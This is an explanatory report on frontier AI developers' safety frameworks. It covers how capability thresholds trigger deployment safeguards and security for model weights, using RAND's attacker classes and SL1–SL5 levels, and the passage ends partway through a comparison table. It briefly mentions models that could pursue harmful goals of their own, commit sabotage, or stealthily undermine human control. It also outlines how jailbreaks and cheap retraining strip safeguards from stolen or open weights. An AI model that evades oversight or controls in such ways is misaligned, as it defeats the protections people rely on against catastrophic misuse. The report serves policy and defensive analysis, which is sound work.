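# Capability thresholds and the protection of model weights in frontier developers' safety frameworks

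## Why a safety claim depends on who holds the weights

A frontier safety framework is a policy that an AI developer publishes about its most capable models. The developer names the abilities it considers dangerous, such as helping someone with little training make a biological weapon, and commits to protecting a model more strongly once the model has them. Some of the protections limit what users can get out of the model, and the rest guard against theft of its weights, the numbers set during training that make up the model. By December 2025, twelve companies had published a framework, and eleven of the frameworks covered the security of weights, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, the research group that first proposed such policies.

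When a developer says that a model is safe to offer to the public, the claim covers the model together with the filters, monitoring and account rules around it. The frameworks address theft because someone who steals the weights gets the model without those safeguards.

### Safeguards inside and outside the weights

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts these numbers until the model answers well, so they contain whatever the model has learned. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI put the weights of its model Kimi K3 online for anyone to download. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and the news site Forkast put the download at about 1.56 terabytes, which fits on a single portable drive. Running a model this large takes a lot of specialised hardware, but people can rent that hardware, and anyone who has the file can also alter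 it.

Some safeguards are built into the weights. Refusal training changes the weights so that the model declines certain requests, and any copy of the weights includes this behavior. A developer can also filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it.

Much of what developers rely on against the gravest misuse operates outside the model. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the company's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) package of deployment and security protections, first applied to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The main deployment protection is a set of classifiers, separate language models that check Claude's inputs and outputs in real time and block a narrow range of content (at first, only content about biological weapons). Slower monitoring of conversations afterwards is more accurate than the classifiers but cannot stop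 misuse as it happens. Anthropic also pays outsiders who report a universal jailbreak, a prompting strategy that reliably gets past all the defences, and aims to reinforce its classifiers within days to weeks. Organisations with a legitimate need for blocked material can apply for an exemption. The company can also close accounts, as it said it had done in 2026 after people used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. These measures, together with refusal training, are usually called deployment safeguards.

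Safeguards against jailbreaks have become harder to beat. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak in earlier tests and several hours in later ones, a roughly 40-fold rise (UKTN, 2025). The institute still found a way past every system it tested, so at least as of late 2025, the safeguards could delay experts by several hours but not stop them. Most of that protection is missing when someone holds the weights.

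### What theft removes

Every safeguard outside the model itself runs on computers that the developer controls or has arranged to control. A thief who runs a stolen copy elsewhere does not have to defeat the classifiers or hide from the monitoring, because neither is there.

Developers acknowledge that their safety claims depend on who holds the weights. Anthropic gave this as the reason for protecting weights. Magic, a smaller company that builds coding models, wrote in its policy that its deployment measures are "generally contingent on the models being securely in our possession", and Amazon said its security measures were meant to keep attackers from removing or bypassing its guardrails. METR, which quotes both policies, states the point as a general rule.

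A developer whose weights are stolen loses the ability to notice repeated misuse and fix jailbreaks, as well as to block single answers. Anthropic asked biosecurity experts how a model might contribute to a weapon, and concluded that most of the danger lies in long projects, where the work often fails and the person keeps coming back for more help. On the developer's service, each return gives the developer another chance to notice the user, and a jailbreak that works this month may not work next month. The developer can't update a stolen copy, so once a thief finds a way around its refusals, that method keeps working.

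A developer cannot take back a model once others have copies of its weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it runs on its own service. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old one. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, so it has no reliable way to stop people from using the copies they have downloaded. At the time of the comparison, that model had over three million downloads a month from a single site. If a closed model's weights are stolen, the developer also has no reliable way to stop their use, and it may not know about the theft.

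A stolen model keeps its refusal training, but a thief who wants to remove it can probably do so quickly. The evidence comes from models with openly published weights, which anyone can experiment on, and a thief is in much the same position as someone who has downloaded one. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, a 2025 post from the UK AI Security Institute, examines training methods designed to make safeguards hard to remove, and reports that an attacker can undo the current ones within minutes using dozens of training examples. Ordinary refusal training is presumably at least as easy to remove. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an older experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 for under $200 of computing. Kimi K3 has forty times as many parameters. If the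 cost rose in proportion, which is a crude assumption, it would be about $8,000, which anyone able to steal a frontier model's weights could easily afford.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the fair point that many users of open models lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and that the concern is with highly motivated malicious actors. This point applies less to stolen weights, because a group that has broken into a frontier developer has already shown both skill and motivation.

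Of the safeguards inside the model, filtering the training data has the best claim to last, but researchers disagree about whether it does. The UK AI Security Institute, working with the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, found that filtering could be over ten times more effective at resisting hostile retraining than defences that developers add after training. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) disputes this result. Its experiments reproduced the same apparent resistance, with few resources, in a model trained on unfiltered data, which suggests that filtering may contribute little or nothing.

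Even if the optimists are right, filtering would do little for the models at issue in these frameworks. A capability threshold is a described level of dangerous ability that requires stronger safeguards once a model reaches it. A model that has reached one has, by definition, learned the dangerous ability. Where filtering works, the model stays below the threshold, and guarding its weights is less pressing.

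To meet its ASL-3 deployment standard, Anthropic has to show through red-teaming, in which testers try to break the safeguards, that attackers with realistic access and resources are highly unlikely to get consistent help that greatly raises their ability to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic noted in a footnote that further training is likely to remove safeguards easily, so "it may be difficult or impossible for these red-teaming tests to pass" if it releases the weights or lets untrusted users retrain the model without moderation. (*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites Zhan and colleagues, who removed a closed model's protections by retraining it through the developer's own service.) The footnote concerns deliberate release, but a thief could retrain stolen weights in the same way. Anthropic's stated belief that Claude Opus 4 was robust to persistent attempts at misuse therefore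 applied only to the model on servers where Anthropic's safeguards were running, not to a copy held by someone else.

### Two routes to misuse

An attacker can reach a model through the developer's service or by stealing its weights. An attacker who uses the service like any other customer has to get past the deployment safeguards. One who steals the weights can run the model elsewhere. Better classifiers reduce the risk of misuse through the service but not the risk from theft.

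Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a catastrophe in a given year is 1% through the service and 2% through theft of the weights. If the two are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (0.99 × 0.98), or 2.98%. For numbers this small, adding them is close enough. Now suppose the developer makes the service ten times harder to misuse, so that the 1% falls to 0.1%.

| | Through the service | Through theft | Either |
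|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1% | 2% | about 3% |
| Service ten times harder to misuse | 0.1% | 2% | about 2.1% |
| Theft half as likely to end in catastrophe | 1% | 1% | about 2% |
| Both changes | 0.1% | 1% | about 1.1% |

A tenfold improvement in the service removes less than a third of the total risk, and further work on it cannot bring the total below 2%. Halving the theft risk lowers the total slightly more than the tenfold improvement does.

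This all depends on the starting values, which nobody knows. If the chance of a catastrophe were 5% through the service and 0.1% through theft, nearly all the effort should go into classifiers. The theft figure is itself the chance that someone steals the weights multiplied by the chance that the thief, or somebody the thief passes them to, then causes a catastrophe. A spy agency that steals a model to help its country's industry catch up may never use it for weapons work. But if the agency lets the weights leak onto the internet, the model in effect becomes an open-weight one.

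The calculation also treats the routes as separate, though they probably affect each other. As the service gets harder to misuse, theft becomes more attractive to those able to attempt it, so the 2% might rise. However, far more people can open an account than can break into a well-defended company, and an attacker who cannot steal the weights can only try to misuse the service. This is a reasonable argument for putting deployment safeguards first while security is still adequate against the expected thieves. Security may not be adequate now. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, reported that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic below level 3 on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND, which grades protection by the strongest attacker it should stop.

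### "If a model can do X, then we protect it to level Y"

Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) warned in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind's announcement of its framework, that strong protection measures may slow innovation and make useful capabilities less widely accessible. Guarding every model as though it were dangerous would be wasteful, but security takes time to build, so developers have to decide how to guard a dangerous model before one exists.

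The frameworks address this with a conditional promise that if a model reaches a certain level of capability, called a capability threshold, the developer will protect it to a specified level. That protection normally has two parts, one for each route to misuse. Deployment safeguards cover the service, and a security standard sets the required level of protection against theft of the weights.

Anthropic's policy in May 2025, for example, set a threshold at the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. If a model reached that threshold, Anthropic had to make its service robust to persistent attempts at misuse and keep the weights highly protected against theft by most attackers. Dragan and colleagues similarly divided Google DeepMind's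 measures into security against exfiltration (copying a model out of the company) and deployment measures against misuse.

In the version of its framework that METR compared, OpenAI promises that a model reaching its High threshold will have safeguards before deployment and security controls during development. The security controls come earlier because a thief can take weights that are still in training, before there is a service to misuse.

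METR proposed safety frameworks of this kind in 2023, and Anthropic published the first in September of that year. OpenAI followed in late 2023. Google DeepMind followed on 17 May 2024, when it still considered the risks beyond the reach of existing models. Sixteen companies agreed at the AI Seoul Summit that month to publish similar policies, and four more joined later. California's Senate Bill 53 has since written some of this practice into law, requiring large frontier developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds and how they secure unreleased weights.

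Anthropic (2026) wrote that it made its first policy conditional to try to set rules for risks that did not yet exist but could emerge quickly. It specified the nearer levels in detail and left the distant ones largely undefined. In version 3.0, from February 2026, it loosened its commitments by separating the protections it plans to pursue whatever its competitors do from a more ambitious map of capabilities and protections that it recommends to the whole industry. It did so partly because models had come close to thresholds and nobody could tell whether they had crossed them, and because a company might be unable to achieve the strongest protections alone.

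## The scale used to grade attackers and security

Anthropic's 2025 standard is protection against theft by most attackers, so its meaning depends on which attackers count. Several developers specify this with a scale that RAND (2024) set out in *Securing AI Model Weights*. RAND observed that the early frameworks often matched security to the kinds of attacker a model should withstand, but gave no concrete plans for that security. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 staff of frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. They sorted attackers into five classes, listed the ways an attacker might reach the weights, and estimated which classes could use each one. From this they worked out what it would take to stop each class.

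### Five classes of attacker

RAND calls the classes operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, and defines each by the size of the operation.

| Class | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Typical attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional skill | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hacker |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hacker working alone |
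| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Crime syndicate, disgruntled employee |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Intelligence agency on an ordinary operation |
| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | One of the most capable states, on a top-priority operation |

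Each class includes the abilities of the classes below it. Insiders are hard to place on this scale because an employee has much less money and skill than a crime syndicate but already has access to sensitive systems. RAND put the two in the same class because robust defence against either takes a comparable investment.

The budgets understate states' advantage because they include only spending on the one operation. An intelligence agency also has legal cover, intercepted communications and reusable hacking tools that it developed earlier.

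RAND listed 38 attack routes in nine groups. Some are ordinary, such as guessing passwords or exploiting outdated software. Others involve bribing an employee, tampering with a supplier's equipment or picking up signals that computer hardware gives off. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these routes, and some cost very little. For example, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

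For each route, the experts estimated the chance that a single operation would succeed against an average technology company with only basic security. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, 2 means 20–40%, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80%. An operation counts as a success if it gets the attacker closer to the weights, since a theft may combine several routes. RAND's scores for seven of the routes differ sharply between the classes.

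| Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking staff (social engineering) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and using an unknown software flaw | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting into a network with no outside connection | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Placing an agent as a job candidate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Picking up signals from hardware | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
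| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Nine of the 38 attack routes score 1 for every attacker class up to OC3, but higher for states. A company that has only worried about criminals may have no defence against these routes. RAND's text gives the number of such routes as eight in one place and about a dozen in another.

The scores are rounded summaries of expert opinion. The experts largely agreed about attackers up to OC3 but agreed much less about what states can do. RAND warned that the scores might be too low, partly because most advanced state operations never become public.

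### From SL1 to SL5

Each security level has the same number as the attacker class it should stop, and includes the measures of the levels below it. RAND first placed each defence in the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on the route it blocks, then adjusted the lists with the experts. For example, bribery becomes feasible at OC3, and programmes for detecting disloyal employees start at SL3. Protection against leaking signals starts at SL4.

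**SL1** should stop amateurs, such as hobbyist hackers. The company requires a second proof of identity at login, keeps a log of who has had access, and updates its software fairly often. It gets some of this protection by using a mainstream cloud provider.

**SL2** should stop a professional hacker working alone, or a skilled group that is not trying especially hard. A company at this level keeps the weights on servers and never on employees' own machines, has outsiders review its security, and rewards people who report flaws. RAND described SL2 as mostly good industry practice, applied without blind spots. The level does not cover insiders, whom RAND counted among the biggest risks for a company at SL2.

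**SL3** should stop a crime syndicate or a disgruntled employee. The defender now has to assume the attacker is already inside, or knows of a flaw that nobody else has found. Staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying them difficult, and sensitive actions can require approval from more than one person. Two independent layers of security protect the weights, so one failure is not enough to lose them.

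**SL4** should stop most ordinary operations by the leading intelligence agencies. The most capable countries can run more than 100 such operations a year. At this level, RAND no longer relies on software alone. Hardware limits how fast data can leave the machines that store the weights, and a technique called confidential computing protects the weights while a chip is using them. The number of independent layers of security rises to four.

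**SL5** is meant to defend against the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority. Except when the model is serving users, its weights stay on a completely isolated network. Nobody can enter the site unsupervised, and there are eight independent layers of security. Even so, RAND says only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of its attackers, whereas it says systems at the lower levels "can likely thwart" theirs.

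### What a level does not guarantee

RAND gives each level a definition, which describes a result, and a benchmark, which lists measures that should roughly achieve it. A developer could adopt every measure on the SL3 list, implement some badly, and lose its weights to a criminal gang. Another could reach SL3 by different means. RAND wrote that its benchmarks are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and it set no pass mark and offered no certificate. It did suggest that a developer that consistently falls short of a benchmark may well lack that level of protection.

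Strong defences in one area do not make up for weak ones elsewhere, so a developer with SL4 physical security and SL2 software security does not reach SL3. Similarly, a well-guarded data centre is little help if a second copy of the weights sits on a less secure machine.

The definition of SL4 also doesn't quantify "likely", and the chance of a theft grows with each attempt. Suppose a developer's security stops nine out of ten ordinary state operations, which seems a fair reading of "likely", and the developer faces ten independent attempts in a year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, so a developer could meet the definition of SL4 and still be more likely than not to lose its weights that year.

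The experts nearly agreed on what belongs in SL1 and SL2, and they differed mostly on details over SL3. They disagreed much more about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. If the first group is right, a developer that goes beyond SL3 loses a good deal of productivity for little benefit. If the second is right, nobody can provide the protection SL5 is meant to give. RAND's levels are a compromise between these views, so a claim to have reached SL4 or SL5 deserves more doubt than a claim to have reached SL2.

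### How far off the top levels are

In 2024, RAND named eight urgent steps, including keeping fewer copies of the weights, letting fewer people use them and setting up insider threat programmes. It thought most were feasible within about a year if developers prioritised them.

RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" and expected that developers would need help from the national security community to put all of its measures in place. Anthropic cited this judgement in 2026 when it explained why it was loosening its commitments. RAND gave five years as an example, not a forecast, of how long it might take to develop and install the defences needed against the most capable attackers. It doubted that the work would happen unless somebody pressed for it.

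Much of the difficulty comes from serving customers over the internet. A developer can isolate weights that it uses only for research, but a commercial model has to answer queries from outside. RAND therefore called for new hardware that would hold the weights and return answers without releasing the weights.

RAND's later paper *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a data centre that RAND thinks could be built today with existing technology, including devices that let data travel in only one direction. It would have limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access, and RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. These restrictions make it a poor fit for companies with millions of customers, so the 2024 judgement probably still holds for them.

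### Turning the scale into requirements

The most detailed attempt to specify SL5 comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that began in March 2025. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the group's participants include decision-makers at AI companies, chip providers and data centre operators. The group wants developers to have the ability, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to do so. It published the first draft of its standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), in March 2026.

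Under the draft, a developer keeps the weights in enclaves, each inside a single facility and on a network with no outside connection. A physical limit on bandwidth at the edge of each enclave should prevent theft even if the other defences fail. Larger transfers between enclaves would have to travel on encrypted physical media. These restrictions could be a major drawback, because the developer might no longer be able to train one model across several sites.

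Thiergart and colleagues say they do not know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, or whether anyone can secure long-distance links against a state. Commercial AI chips fall short of the draft's requirements, and new chip security features take years to develop, which makes 2028 look optimistic. The first draft concentrates on work that developers must start early, such as construction and hardware, and leaves many other necessary controls to later versions.

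The draft builds on a general catalogue of security controls published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST is itself now adapting the catalogue for AI systems and plans to cover model weights among other components. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, a co-author of the RAND report, proposes that the United States pursue SL5 through a national effort.

RAND has also applied the scale to protecting the techniques that developers use to build models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) keeps the same five attacker classes and identifies 44 attack routes. Six of these are new, because an employee can give away a technique in conversation. A developer might reasonably choose SL4 for its weights and only the equivalent of SL2 for its techniques, so anyone who claims a level now has to specify what that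 level protects.

None of this yet gives an outsider a settled test to apply. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 experts and leaders from industry, government and civil society what AI security most needed. Protocols for auditing AI companies ranked seventh in importance, and specifications for the most demanding attack tests ranked second in cost-effectiveness. Three of the twelve authors work for Irregular, which sells such tests and audits, and they disclose that the company could profit from the recommendations. RAND asked its independent reviewers to look for bias arising from this conflict of interest. A national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets ranked first in importance, which suggests that the participants did not expect companies to keep those states out by defence alone.

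### Where leading developers stand

There is little public evidence about developers' current levels. RAND found in 2024 that frontier developers had not yet fully carried out its eight urgent steps. One of those steps was to keep all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems, which RAND treats as critical to SL2. Another was to set up insider threat programmes, which start at SL3. This suggests that the typical frontier developer had not reached SL3 at the time, and perhaps not even SL2.

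In a May 2025 talk, *Security*, a co-leader of the SL5 Task Force estimated that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving towards a solid SL3, with perhaps a few very advanced ones starting on parts of SL4. The speaker stressed that this was a personal estimate and that nobody states the levels publicly. The speaker probably hears more than most outsiders, but also leads an effort to raise security.

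Mehta reported in 2026 that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic below SL3. The report fits this estimate and suggests that the move to SL3 was slow. If the report is right, a well-resourced criminal group or a disgruntled employee would have had a realistic chance of stealing weights from either company.

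## Which capabilities trigger which security requirement

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published the most detailed rules on how well they must protect a model with a given capability. They broadly agree on which capabilities are dangerous, but agree much less on how much security each one requires. They also differ in how much discretion they keep to decide that less security is enough.

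### Anthropic's required standards in 2025

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) remains the clearest example of a strict trigger, although Anthropic has since replaced it. It set two capability thresholds for weapons and two for AI research.

The lower weapons threshold, CBRN-3 (for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), concerned help for people with basic technical backgrounds. Anthropic compared what someone could achieve with full access to the model against what they could achieve using the online resources of 2023. It assumed that the person had funding and up to a year, but no specialised expertise at the start. The fixed 2023 baseline matters because, if Anthropic compared each model with the tools available when it came out, a series of models could each add a little help without any of them crossing the threshold.

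A model at CBRN-3 needed ASL-3 deployment protections and ASL-3 security, which is designed to protect against criminals and most other non-state attackers. The higher threshold, CBRN-4, applied to models that could help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. Anthropic defined it as the ability to bring a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists close to the level of a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. Anthropic expected CBRN-4 to require a further standard, ASL-4, which it had not yet described in detail.

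The first research threshold, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. It required ASL-3 security but not the ASL-3 deployment protections. Instead, Anthropic would have to write a case explaining how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing harmful goals of their own.

The AI R&D-5 threshold was a doubling of the pace of progress, measured in effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method. Anthropic roughly estimated that effective compute grew 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. At double that pace, it would grow by a factor of 35 × 35 in a year, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000. The threshold required at least ASL-4 security, which would have to protect against theft by states.

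Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cyber operations. Anthropic listed them as a capability to investigate, partly because defenders might benefit enough to make stronger security unnecessary.

Anthropic could store a model only if it had the required security, even if it never released the model. If it could not meet ASL-3 at once, it could use interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as keeping the weights on a single-purpose isolated network. If it could not do that either, it had to delete the weights. It also had to monitor new models during training and pause training if one became as capable as a model that already needed ASL-3 security. Training could resume once the security was in place, even if the deployment protections were unfinished.

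Testing was the weak point. Anthropic required a full assessment only after a fourfold rise in effective compute, or after six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out a model's abilities. It tried to allow for progress between tests with forecasts, but it called them informal.

### Anthropic's plans and recommendations in 2026

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. Like version 3.0, it separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations to the industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

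The first threshold resembles CBRN-3, but it covers only chemical and biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. It describes their security component only as "a number of noteworthy security controls" and adds that specifics may change. It recommends that the industry take precautions against opportunistic theft of weights. ASL-3 also covers organised crime, so Anthropic's own plan is probably stricter than its recommendation at this threshold.

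The order reverses at the second threshold, for novel chemical and biological weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model reaches this threshold if a well-resourced team could use it instead of recruiting one of the few hundred or so leading specialists. Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to a wider range of uses. For the industry, it recommends "security roughly in line with RAND SL4", adding that the level depends on which attackers remain outside any credible system of rules. The gap is large because ASL-3 doesn't cover states that specifically target the company, while SL4 should stop most of their ordinary operations.

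A third threshold covers AI systems with enough access and autonomy that they could plausibly commit sabotage leading to a later catastrophe. It takes over some of the purpose of AI R&D-4, but Anthropic did not assign it a level of protection against theft.

The last threshold is automated research, which a model can reach in either of two ways:

- It could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.
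- Progress in AI could double in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation, with the trend likely to accelerate further.

As in the older policy, doubling the speed of progress means squaring the yearly growth factor. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold. In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that it would not count a case where AI tools kept progress steady while other sources of progress slowed.

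At this threshold, Anthropic plans ambitious security research projects and comprehensive logs of its AI development, which AI systems would search for threats. It sets no security level for itself. For the industry, it again recommends roughly SL4, and says developers should argue that theft would not make even groups backed by top-tier states significantly more dangerous. SL4 seems too low to support that argument, because a model that automates AI research would presumably be a top-priority target for states, and such a target calls for SL5.

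Anthropic promises to delay development in some circumstances. If it has, or will soon have, a model at the automated research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their protections before going ahead. Neither promise applies to the weapons thresholds. Anthropic could therefore keep a model able to help design a novel pathogen under ASL-3 security without breaking the policy, though it says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too.

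Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that a developer that pauses alone may leave the least careful companies to set the pace. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, concludes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments a company won't follow in practice. It also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Anthropic can still do more than it has promised. In late 2026 it raised the security standard it required before training its next generation of models and delayed the start of training from November to January, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

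### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a High and a Critical threshold in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of threat.

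Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI has been preparing a replacement for its existing safety framework. In May 2026, OpenAI had also published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices fit Californian and European rules. OpenAI (2026) said the older framework remained the foundation.

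In biology and chemistry, a High model gives novices meaningfully more help in creating known threats than the tools available in 2021 did. In cybersecurity, a High model removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. In self-improvement, a High model helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024.

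All three High thresholds require the same High security controls. The self-improvement threshold requires only these controls, while the other two also require safeguards against misuse before release. OpenAI reasons that reaching the self-improvement threshold may be an early sign of accelerating AI research, and that large investments in security need to be well under way before the Critical level. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that cybersecurity is the only area that triggers safeguards against a misaligned model, and expresses moderate worry about where OpenAI has set the thresholds.

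OpenAI's High security standard is a list of practices, including limiting staff access to what each job needs, requiring more than one person to approve changes to critical infrastructure, monitoring systems around the clock, and having outside auditors check the controls. OpenAI says its practices align with general security standards such as ISO 27001 and NIST SP 800-53. It doesn't name a RAND level and describes the attackers only as external and internal adversaries, so a reader can't tell whether "High" should stop a crime syndicate or a state. The list appears in an appendix of "illustrative" safeguards, although OpenAI introduces it with "We will require".

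The security controls for a High model apply during development, but OpenAI normally tests for High capability just before deployment. It tests earlier only if its forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk during development. A model could therefore be above the threshold for some time before OpenAI finds out. The company partly covers this gap by promising to start work on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross the threshold. OpenAI's November 2026 post, *Managing frontier AI risk*, adds a safety review before each move from research to internal use and from internal use to release. The review covers both the model and its safeguards, though much of the post is about containing models rather than preventing theft.

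The Critical thresholds are far more demanding:

- In biology and chemistry, the model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without human help.
- In cybersecurity, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal.
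- In self-improvement, it could fully automate AI research. One sign would be a superhuman research agent. Another would be progress at five times the 2024 speed, sustained for several months.

In each area, OpenAI's rule is to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It had no such standard in 2025 and expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, the first model it had placed at that level.

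### Google's critical and tracked levels

Google DeepMind follows version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April. Its main thresholds are critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further protection. Version 3.1 added tracked capability levels for risks that are significant but not severe. One covers weapons, and another covers models stealthy enough and aware enough of their surroundings that Google cannot rule out that they would significantly undermine human control. Google recommends a numbered security level for every critical level, but none for the tracked levels.

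Google also sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level, to flag that a model might reach the level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan, which usually involves applying protections. If Google judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, it can move the alert threshold instead. Moving the threshold is reasonable if the test was badly calibrated, but it means that an alert need not lead to any new security.

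For misuse, version 3.1 raised the recommendation to SL2+, a level Google defined itself. It starts from RAND's SL2 and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. These may include a dedicated insider risk team, background checks on staff with sensitive access, and tests that simulate skilled, persistent attackers. Google says it follows RAND's goals for each level, not RAND's lists of measures. SL2+ seems to fall between SL2 and SL3, but Google does not specify which measures the level must include.

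Google recommends SL2+ at all three misuse thresholds, for different reasons. The weapons threshold covers models that could help people with low to medium resources. Google argues that such people are unlikely to be able to steal weights as capably as RAND's OC3 attackers, a class that includes crime syndicates. The weakness of this argument is that a capable group could steal the weights and then sell or leak them to people who couldn't have stolen them. Google itself says that a leak of such a model could be highly damaging.

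A model reaches the cyber threshold if it sufficiently increases the harm expected from high-impact attacks. Google accepts that well-resourced states might want such a model, but thinks that automated defence could limit the damage and that stronger security would hold back innovation too much. The third misuse threshold covers models that can systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Google calls this threshold exploratory and expects the harm to develop slowly enough for society to respond.

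Google recommends stronger security for AI research. A model reaches the acceleration level, which calls for SL3, once people have used it to speed up AI development substantially beyond historical rates. A model could therefore be capable of causing the acceleration, and be well worth stealing, for some time before anyone can measure the effect. Google chose SL3 rather than a higher level partly because it expects the acceleration to come from models combined with other systems and working methods, which would make stolen weights alone less useful.

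At the automation level, a model could do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. Google recommends SL4 for this level because someone with enough computing power could quickly use such a model to build much more dangerous ones. It stresses that the whole field would have to adopt SL4.

Google assesses each new frontier model before its first external deployment, although it may skip this for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. If a model has reached a misuse threshold, Google needs deployment safeguards only for external release, but it needs security that it considers adequate both to release the model and to develop it further. Google could therefore continue training the model before its misuse filters are finished.

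### The thresholds compared

The table covers the two versions of Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's version 2 and Google's version 3.1. For Anthropic 3.4, "plan" means the company's own commitment and "industry" means its recommendation.

| Framework and capability | Threshold | Security for the weights | When the duty begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.2, CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds" make and use weapons | ASL-3 | On storing the model; during training for later models as capable |
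| Anthropic 2.2, CBRN-4 | "Substantially uplift" moderately resourced state weapons programmes | ASL-4 expected | Anthropic must define the safeguards before training such a model |
| Anthropic 2.2, AI R&D-4 | "Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher" | ASL-3 | As for CBRN-3 |
| Anthropic 2.2, AI R&D-5 | "Dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" | At least ASL-4 | As for CBRN-4 |
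| Anthropic 3.4, known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds | Plan: ASL-3 or better. Industry: precautions against opportunistic theft | No stage named; ASL-3 already applies |
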